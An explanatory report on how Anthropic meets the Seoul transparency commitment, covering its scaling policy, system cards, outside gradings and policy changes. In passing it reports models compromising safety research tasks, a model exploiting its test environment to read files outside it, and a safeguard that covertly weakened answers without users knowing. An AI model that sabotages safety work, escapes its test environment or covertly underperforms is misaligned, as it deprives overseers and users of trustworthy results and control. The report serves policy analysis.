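# Anthropic's public reporting on its safety framework under Seoul commitment VII

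## What commitment VII asks and how the Seoul Tracker graded Anthropic

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments are eight voluntary promises that developers of the most capable AI models made to the governments of the United Kingdom and South Korea at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. Each company agreed to publish and follow a safety framework, which is a policy on how it assesses severe risks from its models and what it does when those risks grow too large. The seventh commits companies to telling the public how they carry out the first six. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, was among the first signatories.

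Sixteen companies signed at the start, including Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, xAI and China's Zhipu.ai, according to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024). On 7 February 2025 officials added more names to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), which MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, identified as Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.AI. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, counted twelve companies with published frameworks in December 2025, including Anthropic, in its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Six signatories had published no such framework when METR compiled its index, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*; IBM had only summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung's framework dealt with on-device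 AI.

The commitments set no penalty for breaking them. In the UK government's press release, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio welcomed the companies' steps towards transparency but said the pledge would "obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures". Michael Sellitto, speaking for Anthropic, endorsed the pledge as a step forward and pointed to the company's existing policies and testing.

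### The first six commitments

Commitment VII covers everything that comes before it in the numbered list, so its reach depends on what companies promise there:

- I: they assess the risks of their frontier models across the whole life cycle, including before deployment, and consider outside evaluations as appropriate.
- II: they set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, and monitor how close a model is to crossing one.
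- III: they explain how they will choose and apply mitigations that keep risks within the thresholds, including security for unreleased model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model).
- IV: they set out what they will do if a model reaches a threshold, which in the extreme means not developing or deploying it at all.
- V: they keep investing in their ability to do all of this.
- VI: they adhere to I to V, and assign the internal roles, responsibilities and resources that adherence takes.

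### Commitment VII, clause by clause

AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a copy held in an online archive of AI policy documents, gives the full wording of commitment VII. Companies first promise to "provide public transparency on the implementation of the above (I-VI)". On a natural reading, this calls for them to report what their risk assessments found, how close a model came to a threshold, which safeguards they put in place, and what they decided when a threshold was reached. Publishing a framework is a separate promise, made in the preamble with its own deadline, and a company could keep it without reporting any of this. Because VI is a promise to adhere to the rest, a company that departs from its own framework must also explain that publicly.

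The preamble also contains a promise to report models' capabilities, limitations and appropriate uses. This promise is easier to keep, because a document full of benchmark results would largely fulfil it, even with little information about whether the company followed its framework.

The commitment lets a company withhold information if publishing it "would increase risk" or would divulge sensitive commercial information "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". The risk exception could cover a detailed account of how a model helped with a pathogen, since that account could itself help someone make one. The wording leaves unclear whether the proportionality test applies to both exceptions. If it applies only to commercial information, any increase in risk, however small, is enough to justify withholding information. If it applies to both, a company has to weigh the danger of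 publishing against the benefit to society. Either way, a company cannot withhold information just because it is commercially sensitive; the harm to the company must outweigh the public's interest in knowing it. But the company makes that judgment itself, and it has no duty to publish its reasoning or mark what it left out.

If a company withholds information from the public, it "should still share" that information with trusted actors, including its home government or a body that government appoints, "as appropriate". This wording is softer than the first half of the commitment, which uses "will". The signatories defined "home government" as that of the country where a company has its headquarters, which for Anthropic is the United States, but they did not define "trusted actors".

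Two events in September 2026 show how much room this leaves. Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, reported that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute for testing. The refusal is hard to call a breach, because Britain co-hosted the Seoul summit but is not Anthropic's home government, and no clause entitles it to test a particular model. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, reported that three days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in an essay that outside evaluators would get permanent access to the company's safety practices. This access fits the trusted-actor clause well, but it adds to public transparency only if the evaluators can publish what they find.

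Two other promises are easy to confuse with VII. The preamble allows companies to change their approach to the commitments over time, provided that they explain the change and their reasons "through public updates". A company that weakens its framework can therefore keep this transparency promise by disclosing the change and the reasons for it, though the weaker framework may no longer satisfy II to IV. Under commitment VIII, companies explain how, "if at all", governments, academics, civil society and the public take part in assessing risks, the adequacy of the framework and the company's adherence to it, so a company that involves none of them could satisfy VIII by saying so.

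### No format, schedule or judge

The only deadline in the commitments is for publishing a safety framework, which was due by the AI summit in France that opened on 10 February 2025. The commitments set no template or interval for the reporting under VII, and no body is responsible for receiving the reports or deciding whether they are sufficient.

Other pledges that Anthropic has joined are more definite. Under the G7's Hiroshima process, a code of conduct for AI developers, companies answer a fixed set of questions for a stated period. This does not guarantee substantive answers, though, and in its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) Anthropic answered by referring readers to its own website. According to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Anthropic and five other companies signed the "Joint Commitment on Frontier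 Responsibilities" at the White House in September 2026, and independent audits are a main element of it. The Seoul signatories made no such arrangement, so each company decides what counts as its report, and anyone who wants to grade it has to devise a standard first.

### What Anthropic offers as its account

Anthropic's safety framework is the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), first published in September 2023, eight months before Seoul. It is based on the idea that safeguards should grow with a model's abilities. Anthropic defines capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that call for stronger protection. These now cover chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and the automation of research in key fields such as AI development. Anthropic tests its models against the thresholds. If a model reaches one, or Anthropic cannot rule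 out that it has, the company applies stricter rules for securing the model's weights and preventing misuse. The best-known set of these rules is AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), which Anthropic first applied in May 2025. Anthropic originally committed to pause if a model gained a given ability before the matching safeguard was ready, but version 3.0 of the policy, from February 2026, dropped the commitment to pause. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026), by the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes two additions: a public roadmap of safety goals, which Anthropic does not treat as hard commitments, and a Risk Report every three to six months. Under the current *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic publishes these reports with redactions for sensitive details such as training methods and the organisations it works with. These grounds for redaction resemble the commercial exception in commitment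 VII.

The closest thing to a formal answer to the Seoul commitments is the voluntary commitments page of Anthropic's Transparency Hub, last updated on 23 July 2026. The page covers several pledges, and Anthropic says it arranged them by theme because they overlap. Each entry has a line of "related commitments". The five entries tagged "AI Seoul Summit's Frontier AI Safety Commitments" cover safety frameworks, risk identification, internal and external risk assessments, information sharing, and public reports on AI systems. (Another tag, "Seoul AI Business Pledge", refers to a different promise.) The page doesn't go through the eight commitments one by one, so a reader who wants Anthropic's answer on commitment IV, for example, has to work out which document contains it. The table matches documents to commitments by subject. These matches are an interpretation, because Anthropic tags the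 pledge as a whole.

| Commitment | What Anthropic offers on the page | Seoul tag |
|---|---|---|
| I, risk assessment | System cards, Risk Reports, a list of testing methods | Yes |
| II, thresholds | The RSP and the Frontier Compliance Framework | Yes |
| III, mitigations | The same two frameworks; a separate entry on cybersecurity | Frameworks only |
| IV, action at a threshold | The RSP; Risk Reports, with decisions on whether to continue | Yes |
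| V, better methods | Published safety research, funding for outside evaluations | Yes |
| VI, adherence and governance | Risk Reports shared with the board; entries on whistleblowing and corporate governance | Risk Reports only |
| VII, public transparency | System cards, Risk Reports and both frameworks | Yes |
| VIII, role of outsiders | Named outside testers, external review of Risk Reports | Yes |

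System cards are the documents Anthropic releases with new models. The Frontier Compliance Framework, published in December 2025, is Anthropic's second framework. It was written to satisfy California's SB 53 and other regulation, while the RSP remains voluntary. Capability reports, in which Anthropic records whether a model has reached a threshold, have no entry of their own. Readers can find that material through a link to a separate page of RSP updates, where Anthropic also explains changes to the policy.

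Two entries that bear directly on commitment VI lack the Seoul tag. One describes an anonymous channel for staff to report suspected violations of Anthropic's RSP commitments, and the other describes the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body with the power to elect board members. The information is public, so the gap is only in presentation. A larger problem is that most of the page only describes Anthropic's practices, such as the kinds of tests it runs and the channels it maintains. To find evidence that Anthropic did what the RSP required in a particular case, a reader has to open the underlying documents.

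Anthropic lists testing work with two trusted actors, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (part of its home government) and the UK AI Security Institute. It does not specify what unpublished information it shares with either.

### The Seoul Tracker

No official body was judging whether companies had kept the pledge, so The Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, graded the sixteen original signatories itself. It released the results as the Seoul Commitment Tracker in February 2025, when the deadline for publishing frameworks arrived. Anthropic got the highest grade, a B-, and six companies got an F, according to a press release of 19 February (The Midas Project, 2025). Ten of the sixteen had failed to publicly fulfil every component of the pledge. The release names Meta, xAI and Mistral AI among the ten but does not list them all.

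The reasons given in the release concern the frameworks' content. The Midas Project credited Anthropic, OpenAI and Google with addressing dangers that safety researchers had warned about, such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and models that deceive their developers. It criticized all the companies for vague and incomplete risk thresholds.

Tyler Johnston, the group's executive director, asked readers not to take the grades too seriously and called the tracker "one opinionated take". He said the grades were based on the quality of the commitments as written and, where there was evidence, as implemented. Those criteria are broader than VII and different from it, since a company could report candidly on a poor framework. The announcement gives only Anthropic's overall grade, a B-, with no separate grade for transparency. That grade dates from February 2025, before Anthropic had applied ASL-3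 to any model and a year before its first Risk Report.

The Midas Project has since become more critical of Anthropic. Gallagher, writing for the group in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* (2026), called the original RSP the strongest safety commitment any frontier company had made, but faulted Anthropic for dropping its promise to pause and for giving regulators a thinner document than the RSP. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that a panel convened by the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, similarly found that Anthropic and three rivals had weakened or eliminated earlier promises to pause. Both criticisms concern what the frameworks contain. But Gallagher also objected that nobody independent checks whether a company followed its framework. This bears on commitment VII because without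 such a check, the public has mainly the company's own word on implementation.

### SaferAI's study of the frameworks

SaferAI, a research organisation that works on AI risk management, published a more detailed grading. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve published frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. The researchers say low scores may be natural in such a young field. But they also calculated that a company adopting the best practices found across all twelve frameworks would score 51%, so Anthropic could have raised its score considerably by adopting commitments that other companies had already made.

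Their finding about wording matters more for VII than the ranking does. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" when describing their most important decisions, including whether to pause development. All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. Stelling and colleagues concluded that it is difficult to determine whether a company has kept commitments this vague. If a company has promised only to consider a pause, even a complete and honest report on implementation can show little more than that it considered one. The researchers also found that some commitments had weakened over time without clear justification, and argued that outsiders need change logs that give reasons so they can distinguish legitimate adaptation from retreat. The Seoul preamble already contains a similar promise.

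The 34% score measures what Anthropic's written framework promises. Stelling and colleagues caution that written commitments may not match practice, and that they scored whether commitments were present, not how good they were. They scored transparency the same way, as one of six headings under risk governance, which is one of the study's four dimensions. They did not assess the reports Anthropic later published.

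Anthropic does much better when reviewers score disclosure. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) graded sixteen companies on their publicly disclosed behaviour under eight promises made to the White House in 2023. Anthropic scored 80% overall and 100% on public reporting. However, the public reporting promise was to report what models can and cannot do and where they are fit for use, which is close to the line in the Seoul preamble and requires less than commitment VII.

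## Capability reports and system cards

Versions 2.0 to 2.2 of the RSP set out how Anthropic would record its test results, the decisions it based on them and the safeguards that followed. These versions applied from October 2024 until version 3.0 replaced them in February 2026. Anthropic wrote in version 2.2 that the policy "helps satisfy" the Seoul commitments.

### From test to decision under RSP 2.0 to 2.2

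The process began with a quick check of whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one to go through full testing. Anthropic's threshold was either a gain on automated tests equal to a fourfold increase in effective compute (a measure that combines computing power with better algorithms) or six months' worth of improvements in fine-tuning and similar techniques. A model that met neither threshold needed no further testing unless the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, asked for it.

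A model above either mark went through a comprehensive assessment. Staff had to work out the most likely routes to serious harm and test whether the model had the skills those routes required. They had to assume that attackers might steal the weights or use prompts to get past the model's refusals, so they also tested versions without the usual safety training. They wrote up the results in a capability report, where they had to make a positive case that the model was far enough below each threshold. If they could not, Anthropic would act as though the model had crossed the threshold.

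Anthropic then had to write a safeguards report for each set of protections that the threshold required. For ASL-3, the report had to show that the protections would withstand persistent attempts at misuse and keep most attackers from stealing the weights. Staff also had to check that the model did not need the next level, ASL-4. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decision on both reports. Before going ahead with a release, they had to share their decision, the reports and any feedback with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic promised to consult outside experts during the assessments, but consulting them before the final decision was optional.

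Anthropic was to publish "key information", including summaries of both reports when it deployed a model, but leave out sensitive details. Most of this information appears in system cards.

| Step | What outsiders could see | What they had to take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Preliminary check | The criteria | That Anthropic applied them correctly to models it did not test further |
| Comprehensive tests | Descriptions and results | That testers drew out the model's full ability |
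| Capability report | A summary, if Anthropic deployed the model | The full argument and the internal criticism of it |
| Safeguards report | A summary, on the same condition | The details of the security controls and how well they work |
| Decision | The outcome and the main reasons | Any objections from staff, outside experts or trustees |

The condition in the third and fourth rows is hard to reconcile with commitment VII. If Anthropic kept a model for internal use or a limited release, it expected to give the evaluation details to a US government body rather than publish them. That would satisfy the Seoul clause on trusted actors. But the signatories also promised to assess risks before deployment, and commitment VII makes exceptions only for dangerous information and commercially sensitive information, not for undeployed models.

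Anthropic also kept part of its biological and chemical weapons threshold private. The published version refers to a model that could "significantly help" people with basic technical training to make and use such weapons. The private part was a list of specific capabilities that would call for stronger protection. Anthropic considered the list sensitive and planned to share it with government AI safety institutes and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The risk exception plausibly covers the list, but without the list an outsider can't compare a test result with the definition that Anthropic's own staff used.

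Anthropic also promised a roughly annual review by a third party. The reviewer would check whether Anthropic had followed the procedure but would not judge whether its decisions were right.

### Claude Opus 4 and the first use of ASL-3

In May 2025 this process led to stricter safeguards for the first time. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and the less capable Claude Sonnet 4 gives a fairly full account of who did what. The Frontier Red Team tested the models and wrote the capability report, which a second internal group, Alignment Stress Testing, reviewed and criticised. The Responsible Scaling Officer and the chief executive then decided to release Opus 4 under ASL-3 and Sonnet 4 under ASL-2.

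The card describes ten biological tests. One trial measured how much the models helped people plan to acquire a biological weapon. In two other tests, experts probed the models for dangerous help, one addressing ASL-3 and the other ASL-4. The rest covered long virology tasks, virology questions with images, weapons knowledge, evasion of the screening that DNA suppliers use, and general laboratory, creative and computational skills. Anthropic reported that Opus 4 did better than its predecessor at virus acquisition tasks and behaved more worryingly in sessions with experts. Several outside testers said it performed "qualitatively differently from any model they had previously tested".

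Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 had reached the threshold for ASL-3 safeguards. It wrote that it could not "clearly rule out ASL-3 risks", which was enough under the RSP for the safeguards to apply, and it called them precautionary and provisional. It had ruled out the need for ASL-4. Anthropic told the public which threshold was in question and how it responded, which is much of what commitments II and IV call for. But that statement could describe a model just short of the threshold or one well past it, and the RSP did not require Anthropic to say which was more likely.

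The people who made the decision also had more information than the public did. Anthropic had tested several snapshots, copies of a model saved at different points in training, and some did better in one field than another. To be cautious, staff included every snapshot's scores in the internal report. In the public card, Anthropic gave results for the final model unless it stated otherwise. Anthropic mentions the Alignment Stress Testing team's criticism in its account of the decision but doesn't say what the team objected to.

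In the accompanying ASL-3 report, the public counterpart of the safeguards report, Anthropic described classifiers that screen requests and answers in real time, and limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. The system card adds some evidence that the screening works. On a large set of plainly harmful requests, Anthropic found that Opus 4 responded harmlessly 98.43% of the time without the new safeguards and 98.76% with them. The safeguards blocked every harmful response when staff reran the biology requests. These were single requests, so the result is weak evidence about the persistent attempts at misuse that ASL-3 is meant to withstand. Outsiders have even less evidence about security, because a detailed account of how Anthropic guards its weights could help someone steal them.

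### Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

By June 2026 a new version of the RSP was in force, and system cards had a narrower formal role. Risk Reports now assess Anthropic's models as a group, and each card explains how a new model changes that assessment. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 covers a single underlying model in two configurations: Fable 5, with extra safeguards for general use, and Mythos 5, with some of them lifted for vetted partners. It gives a finding on each of four threats:

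- Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings: the threat applies. Anthropic judged the risk very low, but higher than for models before Claude Mythos Preview, which it released in April 2026.
- Automated research in key fields: the threat does not yet apply. The model could not stand in for Anthropic's researchers, and the company saw no sustained doubling of its pace of progress because of AI.
- Known chemical and biological weapons (CB-1): Anthropic treats the model as able to give significant help to people with basic training.
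- Novel chemical and biological weapons (CB-2): the model falls short of replacing the scarce experts such work requires, but this was "a much less clear and obvious judgment than with previous models".

Anthropic reported evidence on both sides of the CB-2 decision. The strongest sign of danger came from a harmless stand-in task. Six biologists, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to design a defence against an engineered crop disease. Two of the three teams with generalist biologists outperformed all three teams with specialists, though with only six teams, the skill of a single pair could have changed the result. Graders estimated that the plans would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI. On the other side, reviewers rarely saw ideas they considered new, and the model sometimes carried out plans despite flaws it had already detected. Anthropic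 also acknowledged it could not test in practice whether the model's biological designs would work.

Anthropic even published the unfavourable conclusion that a sophisticated, well-resourced state attacker that made a determined attempt could have "a significant chance" of gaining access to the model's unprotected biological abilities, for instance by stealing the weights. The ASL-3 security standard in Anthropic's earlier policy had never covered states that specifically target the company, and Anthropic kept its existing ASL-3 controls for the new model. Anthropic therefore disclosed both a remaining risk and its decision to release the model anyway, which is the kind of reporting that commitment VII calls for.

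Anthropic set marks for "notable" ability on its automated tests. On virology questions with images, Mythos 5 scored 0.56 against an expert average of 0.221. On two long virology tasks, it scored 0.77 and 0.91 against a mark of 0.80. Anthropic treated these results as one indicator among several, so passing a mark did not determine whether the model had reached a threshold. Readers can inspect Anthropic's reasoning, but they could not have predicted its decision from the scores.

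### Corrections and the hidden safeguard

Anthropic opens its system cards with a dated log of changes. On 25 June, it corrected the summary of the Fable 5 card, which had called alignment risk "low" while the detailed section called it "very low". The error overstated the risk and stood for 16 days in the part that most people read. A day after publishing its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic removed a quotation that came from a different model and updated its account of an outside group's findings. It was slower to correct wrong coding-test figures for Opus 4, which it fixed in September 2025, four weeks after it had published the right ones in another document.

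The most important change to the Fable 5 card concerned safeguards that limited the model's help with frontier AI development. Anthropic worried that Fable 5 would otherwise help other developers build equally risky systems without comparable protections. Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a newsletter review, preserves the original wording: the safeguards "will not be visible to the user". They would make the model less effective through methods such as altering the prompt or steering its internal activity. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic dropped this approach within 48 hours, after a strong public reaction.

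Anthropic says in the revised card that its apps pass such requests to an older Opus model and tell the user. By default, software that connects to Fable 5 directly gets a refusal with a reason. The log's 11 June entry records that Anthropic replaced the "initial version" of the safeguard but omits that this version was invisible to users.

### The CAISS analysis

*CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* makes several complaints, including one about the hidden safeguard. It was produced by the Centre for AI Security and Safety (CAISS) at Simula, a Norwegian research institute. The analysis compares the card with four earlier ones from Anthropic and with cards from OpenAI and Google. It assesses the documentation, not the models, and does not grade Anthropic against the Seoul pledge.

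Their complaint about the first version of the safeguard was fair, though Simula's summary does not mention the correction. Anthropic had disclosed the safeguard in the card, but users could not tell when it was acting. An outside researcher testing Fable 5 on AI development could have mistaken a deliberately weakened answer for the best the model could produce, which would have made independent checks less reliable.

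CAISS also found that Anthropic had stopped disclosing certain details about contaminated training data. Contamination means that a model saw test questions or answers during training, which can inflate its scores. Anthropic had disclosed more in April. According to *Benchmark Contamination*, a third-party summary of the Mythos Preview card, the company had used Claude to compare coding answers with the official solutions and rate how likely the model was to have memorised them. Simula reports that even after the change, Anthropic disclosed more about contamination than OpenAI or Google.

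This omission matters less for commitment VII than for a customer choosing between models. Inflated scores on tests of dangerous abilities would make a model look more capable and so tend to push a company towards stricter safeguards. Anthropic also used unpublished biological sequences, which the model could not have seen in training, for its two automated CB-2 tests.

CAISS found that outsiders could not reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results. Some depended on Anthropic's internal tools, on very large amounts of computing power or on settings that the public cannot use. CAISS called this common across the industry but thought the card overstated how far others could check it. When Simula published its summary, nobody outside Anthropic could rerun tests on either model, because the company had shut both down in response to a US export-control order.

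CAISS's most serious charge was that Anthropic reported declines in safety quietly under a reassuring headline. The UK AI Security Institute's tests had found Mythos 5 about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks. CAISS also pointed to weaker resistance to prompt injection (malicious instructions hidden in material a model reads) and poorer handling of self-harm.

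The card's summary partly supports this. Anthropic mentioned the decline on self-harm there and, for prompt injection, highlighted the best result yet on one external benchmark. It described the model's alignment as roughly comparable to Opus 4.8's and left out the sevenfold increase, which it published only outside the summary. That omission is the most relevant to commitment VII, because misaligned behaviour is one of the threats the RSP covers.

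### The cards that followed

Anthropic has continued to report unflattering findings. In the September 2026 system card for Mythos 5.1, it disclosed that an outside tester saw the model exploit a weakness in its test environment to read files outside it. Anthropic rated the incident low severity and reported it "for transparency".

Anthropic released its next models in November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) found no meaningful differences between the training section of their system card and those of earlier cards. For the June models, *Behold Mythos!* had listed the training data and methods, the architecture and the number of parameters as undisclosed. Anthropic could claim the commercial exception for much of this information, and little of it would show whether the company had followed the RSP.

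Anthropic still relied on judgment to decide whether a model had crossed a threshold. In a new biology exercise, graders estimated that the teams' work would have taken 15 working days without Mythos 5.2, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5, but no team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic again concluded that the model fell short of CB-2. Mowshowitz agreed, but wanted to know what higher number would have changed that conclusion.

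He rejected the finding that the threat from automated research still did not apply. METR had just estimated that AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. In June, Anthropic had relied partly on the absence of a sustained doubling. METR and Anthropic may not be measuring the same thing, but because the estimate is so close to a doubling, readers need to know exactly what Anthropic counts and how long the effect must last.

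### How graders of disclosure rate Anthropic

In the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, a panel of experts gives companies letter grades in several areas of safety. In the summer 2025 edition, the reviewers advised companies to link each test explicitly to the risk it is meant to measure. This is close to the purpose of commitment VII, since readers learn little about commitments I and II from a score unless they know which threshold it concerns. Anthropic's later biology reporting largely follows this advice. In the Fable 5 card, Anthropic assigned its tests to CB-1, CB-2 or both, and described the two automated CB-2 tests as "necessary but insufficient" indicators of danger.

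Anthropic received a B+ for information sharing in the summer 2026 edition. That area only partly overlaps with commitment VII. In the 2025 version, it included incident reporting, which is relevant, but also the publication of system prompts (the standing instructions a company gives its model) and companies' positions on regulation.

Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index has less in common with the pledge. It scores developers on 100 indicators that range from training data and computing power to how people use a model after release. In the December 2025 edition, the average score fell to 40, from 58 a year earlier, and Anthropic ranked near the middle. Some indicators cover risk tests and safeguards, but a developer can score well without reporting on a safety framework. IBM came first with 95, although it was one of the Seoul signatories for which METR found no published framework.

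## Update notes to the Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic published nine versions of the RSP between September 2023 and July 2026. Anthropic (2026) posts dated notes on its RSP page about changes to the policy, and the policy document ends with a changelog that often gives more detail. The notes are relevant to the Seoul promises to explain changes of approach and to report departures from the framework. Critics often conflate whether Anthropic was open about a change with whether the change weakened its promises under commitments II to IV.

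Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic must publish a new version by the day it takes effect, so it need not give outsiders advance notice.

### October 2024: four admitted shortfalls

Version 2.0 took effect on 15 October 2024, five months after the Seoul summit. Anthropic published a review at the same time of how well it had followed version 1.0, and admitted that it had fallen short in four ways.

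| What happened | Anthropic's explanation | What it changed |
|---|---|---|
| Staff finished a round of tests three days after the three-month deadline | The extra time produced better tests | It extended the interval to six months |
| Staff replaced the placeholder tasks in the autonomy test without updating the policy | The policy was ambiguous, and the new tasks better measured work that takes an expert two to eight hours | It clarified the wording |
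| Some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's ability, such as asking it to reason step by step | The risk of substantially underestimating the model was low | It began tracking such gaps |
| Staff did not design the tests in one field to establish a "6x" buffer | Current methods could not predict the buffer with confidence, so staff relied on observation and rough predictions | It replaced the fixed buffer with informal estimates |

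The buffer was a safety margin between a model that passed its tests and one that would reach a threshold, measured in effective compute.

Anthropic concluded that all four posed minimal risk to the safety of its models. Commitment VII calls for this kind of admission, and Anthropic gave a reason in every case. But it did not name the models it had tested or the field that lacked a buffer, and it left details of the weak testing in an internal capability report. Readers therefore had little information with which to check its conclusion about risk.

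Three of the four remedies changed the policy's text, and only the third changed how staff worked. Anthropic said it had learned that its policies needed more flexibility and that it had to track compliance better. A three-day delay for better tests is easy to defend. Still, a company that loosens the rules it breaks will have fewer breaches to report, even if its behaviour stays the same.

Outside readers doubted the claim about weak testing. In the public discussion, an Anthropic employee involved in the RSP corrected it, saying that staff had fallen well short of drawing out the models' full ability, but that the models were so far below the thresholds that better testing would not have changed the result. This account was more candid than the published wording, which was still on the RSP page in 2026.

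Another critic accused Anthropic of quietly downgrading an ASL-3 threshold to a warning sign, then withdrew the accusation after other readers compared the documents. Even careful readers struggled to tell whether the policy had changed, because version 1.0 defined the threshold as a 50% success rate on a set of tasks but elsewhere described those tasks as examples that Anthropic would refine.

Version 2.0 also loosened several rules. Anthropic explained in the changelog that it had replaced tests fixed in advance with a general duty to argue that a model was far enough from each threshold, because fixed tests could miss new risks or prove too cautious. It also turned the autonomy threshold into a checkpoint that led to more testing instead of automatically requiring ASL-3. Critics replied that Anthropic could more easily move a threshold that no longer had a number attached. Anthropic had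 disclosed and explained these changes, so the objection concerns the quality of the thresholds under commitment II.

On the same day, Anthropic described the ASL-3 safeguards it planned to build: four layers of protection against misuse and seventeen security measures, including fake model weights to lure intruders. It labelled the plans non-binding, but readers could compare them with the safeguards it introduced seven months later.

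### Versions 2.1 and 2.2

In its note on version 2.1, dated 31 March 2025, Anthropic reported that it had added a threshold for models that could substantially help moderately resourced state weapons programmes, split its threshold for automated AI research into two levels, and promised to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards.

According to the changelog, Anthropic decided "not to maintain" its earlier promise to define the tests for each safety level before building models at the level below. It reasoned that dangerous abilities do not arrive in neat levels. The note on the web page describes the new promise but omits that it replaced an old one.

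Version 2.2 took effect on 14 May 2025, eight days before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model under ASL-3. Anthropic described the update as "a minor revision, amending a footnote". The footnote concerned insiders who might steal a model's weights. The ASL-3 security standard had excluded from its scope only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning very capable people working for a government. Anthropic now excluded all state-compromised insiders, as well as sophisticated insiders acting on their own.

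Anthropic gave its reasons in the changelog. It argued that the danger from biological weapons at this level came from large numbers of people gaining access to a model without safeguards. It considered a universal jailbreak (a technique that reliably defeats a model's safeguards) more likely to cause this than theft, and said only a few employees could steal the weights. For automated AI research, Anthropic was mainly worried about AI systems sabotaging its work from inside, which doesn't require theft.

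The first argument is weaker than it seems, because a single employee who leaked the weights could give many people a copy without safeguards, and Anthropic could not recall it. A jailbreak may still be the more likely route, but Anthropic can patch one after discovering it.

The Midas Project criticised Anthropic in July 2025 for last-minute changes and unclear language. Both complaints fit version 2.2. Anthropic did not explain in the note or the changelog who counts as "sophisticated", or why it made the change a week before a major release. It also did not say whether its existing controls would have met the old standard. This last omission matters most for commitment VII, because readers cannot tell whether Anthropic corrected a badly written rule or relaxed one it was about to break. Gallagher, writing for the same group in 2026, wrote that across the industry, when safety commitments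 conflict with releasing a model, "the commitments seem to give way". The timing of version 2.2 fits that pattern but does not prove that the release caused the change.

Anthropic therefore disclosed the change and gave reasons for it, as the preamble requires. But the change also narrowed the protection Anthropic promised for its weights, which falls under commitment III, and calling it "minor" understates its significance.

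### February 2026: version 3.0 and the promise to pause

On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the lower of its two thresholds for automated AI research, the ability to do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. The company said that ruling this out was becoming "increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgment than it would like. If the model had crossed the threshold, Anthropic would have had to publish an affirmative case, an argument that identifies the main risks from misaligned models and explains how the company had mitigated them. It published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 anyway, as it had promised when it launched the previous model.

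Two weeks later, in version 3.0, Anthropic removed that threshold and the duty attached to it. It kept only a higher threshold, for AI that doubles the pace of progress. It also dropped the much better-known promise in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which had described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risks acceptable.

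Anthropic's main reason for the change was that one company cannot control the total risk from AI. If it paused while less careful developers carried on, they would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research and influence the industry. It acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen. GovAI reported a second reason, which was that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because crossing one could trigger expensive safeguards or even a pause. In announcing the new version, Anthropic (2026) also said it wanted to make its decisions more transparent and accountable.

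Anthropic kept its ASL-3 protections as a promise that did not depend on its competitors. It moved more demanding measures, such as security that could withstand state attackers, into a list of recommendations for the whole industry. It now promises to delay development in only two situations, both involving models that could automate or dramatically accelerate the work of top research teams:

- Anthropic has a clear lead and cannot yet make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk.
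- All its relevant competitors have strong safeguards, and Anthropic has not yet matched them.

Neither covers a close race against a competitor with weak safeguards, which is the situation Anthropic used to justify the rewrite.

Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, who wrote GovAI's assessment, were at first mostly negative about version 3.0. They thought that dropping the promise made it more likely that Anthropic would release a model with unacceptable risks. But they pointed out that the promise had always had an escape clause. In version 1.0, Anthropic reserved the right to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency". From version 2.0, it could do so if another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

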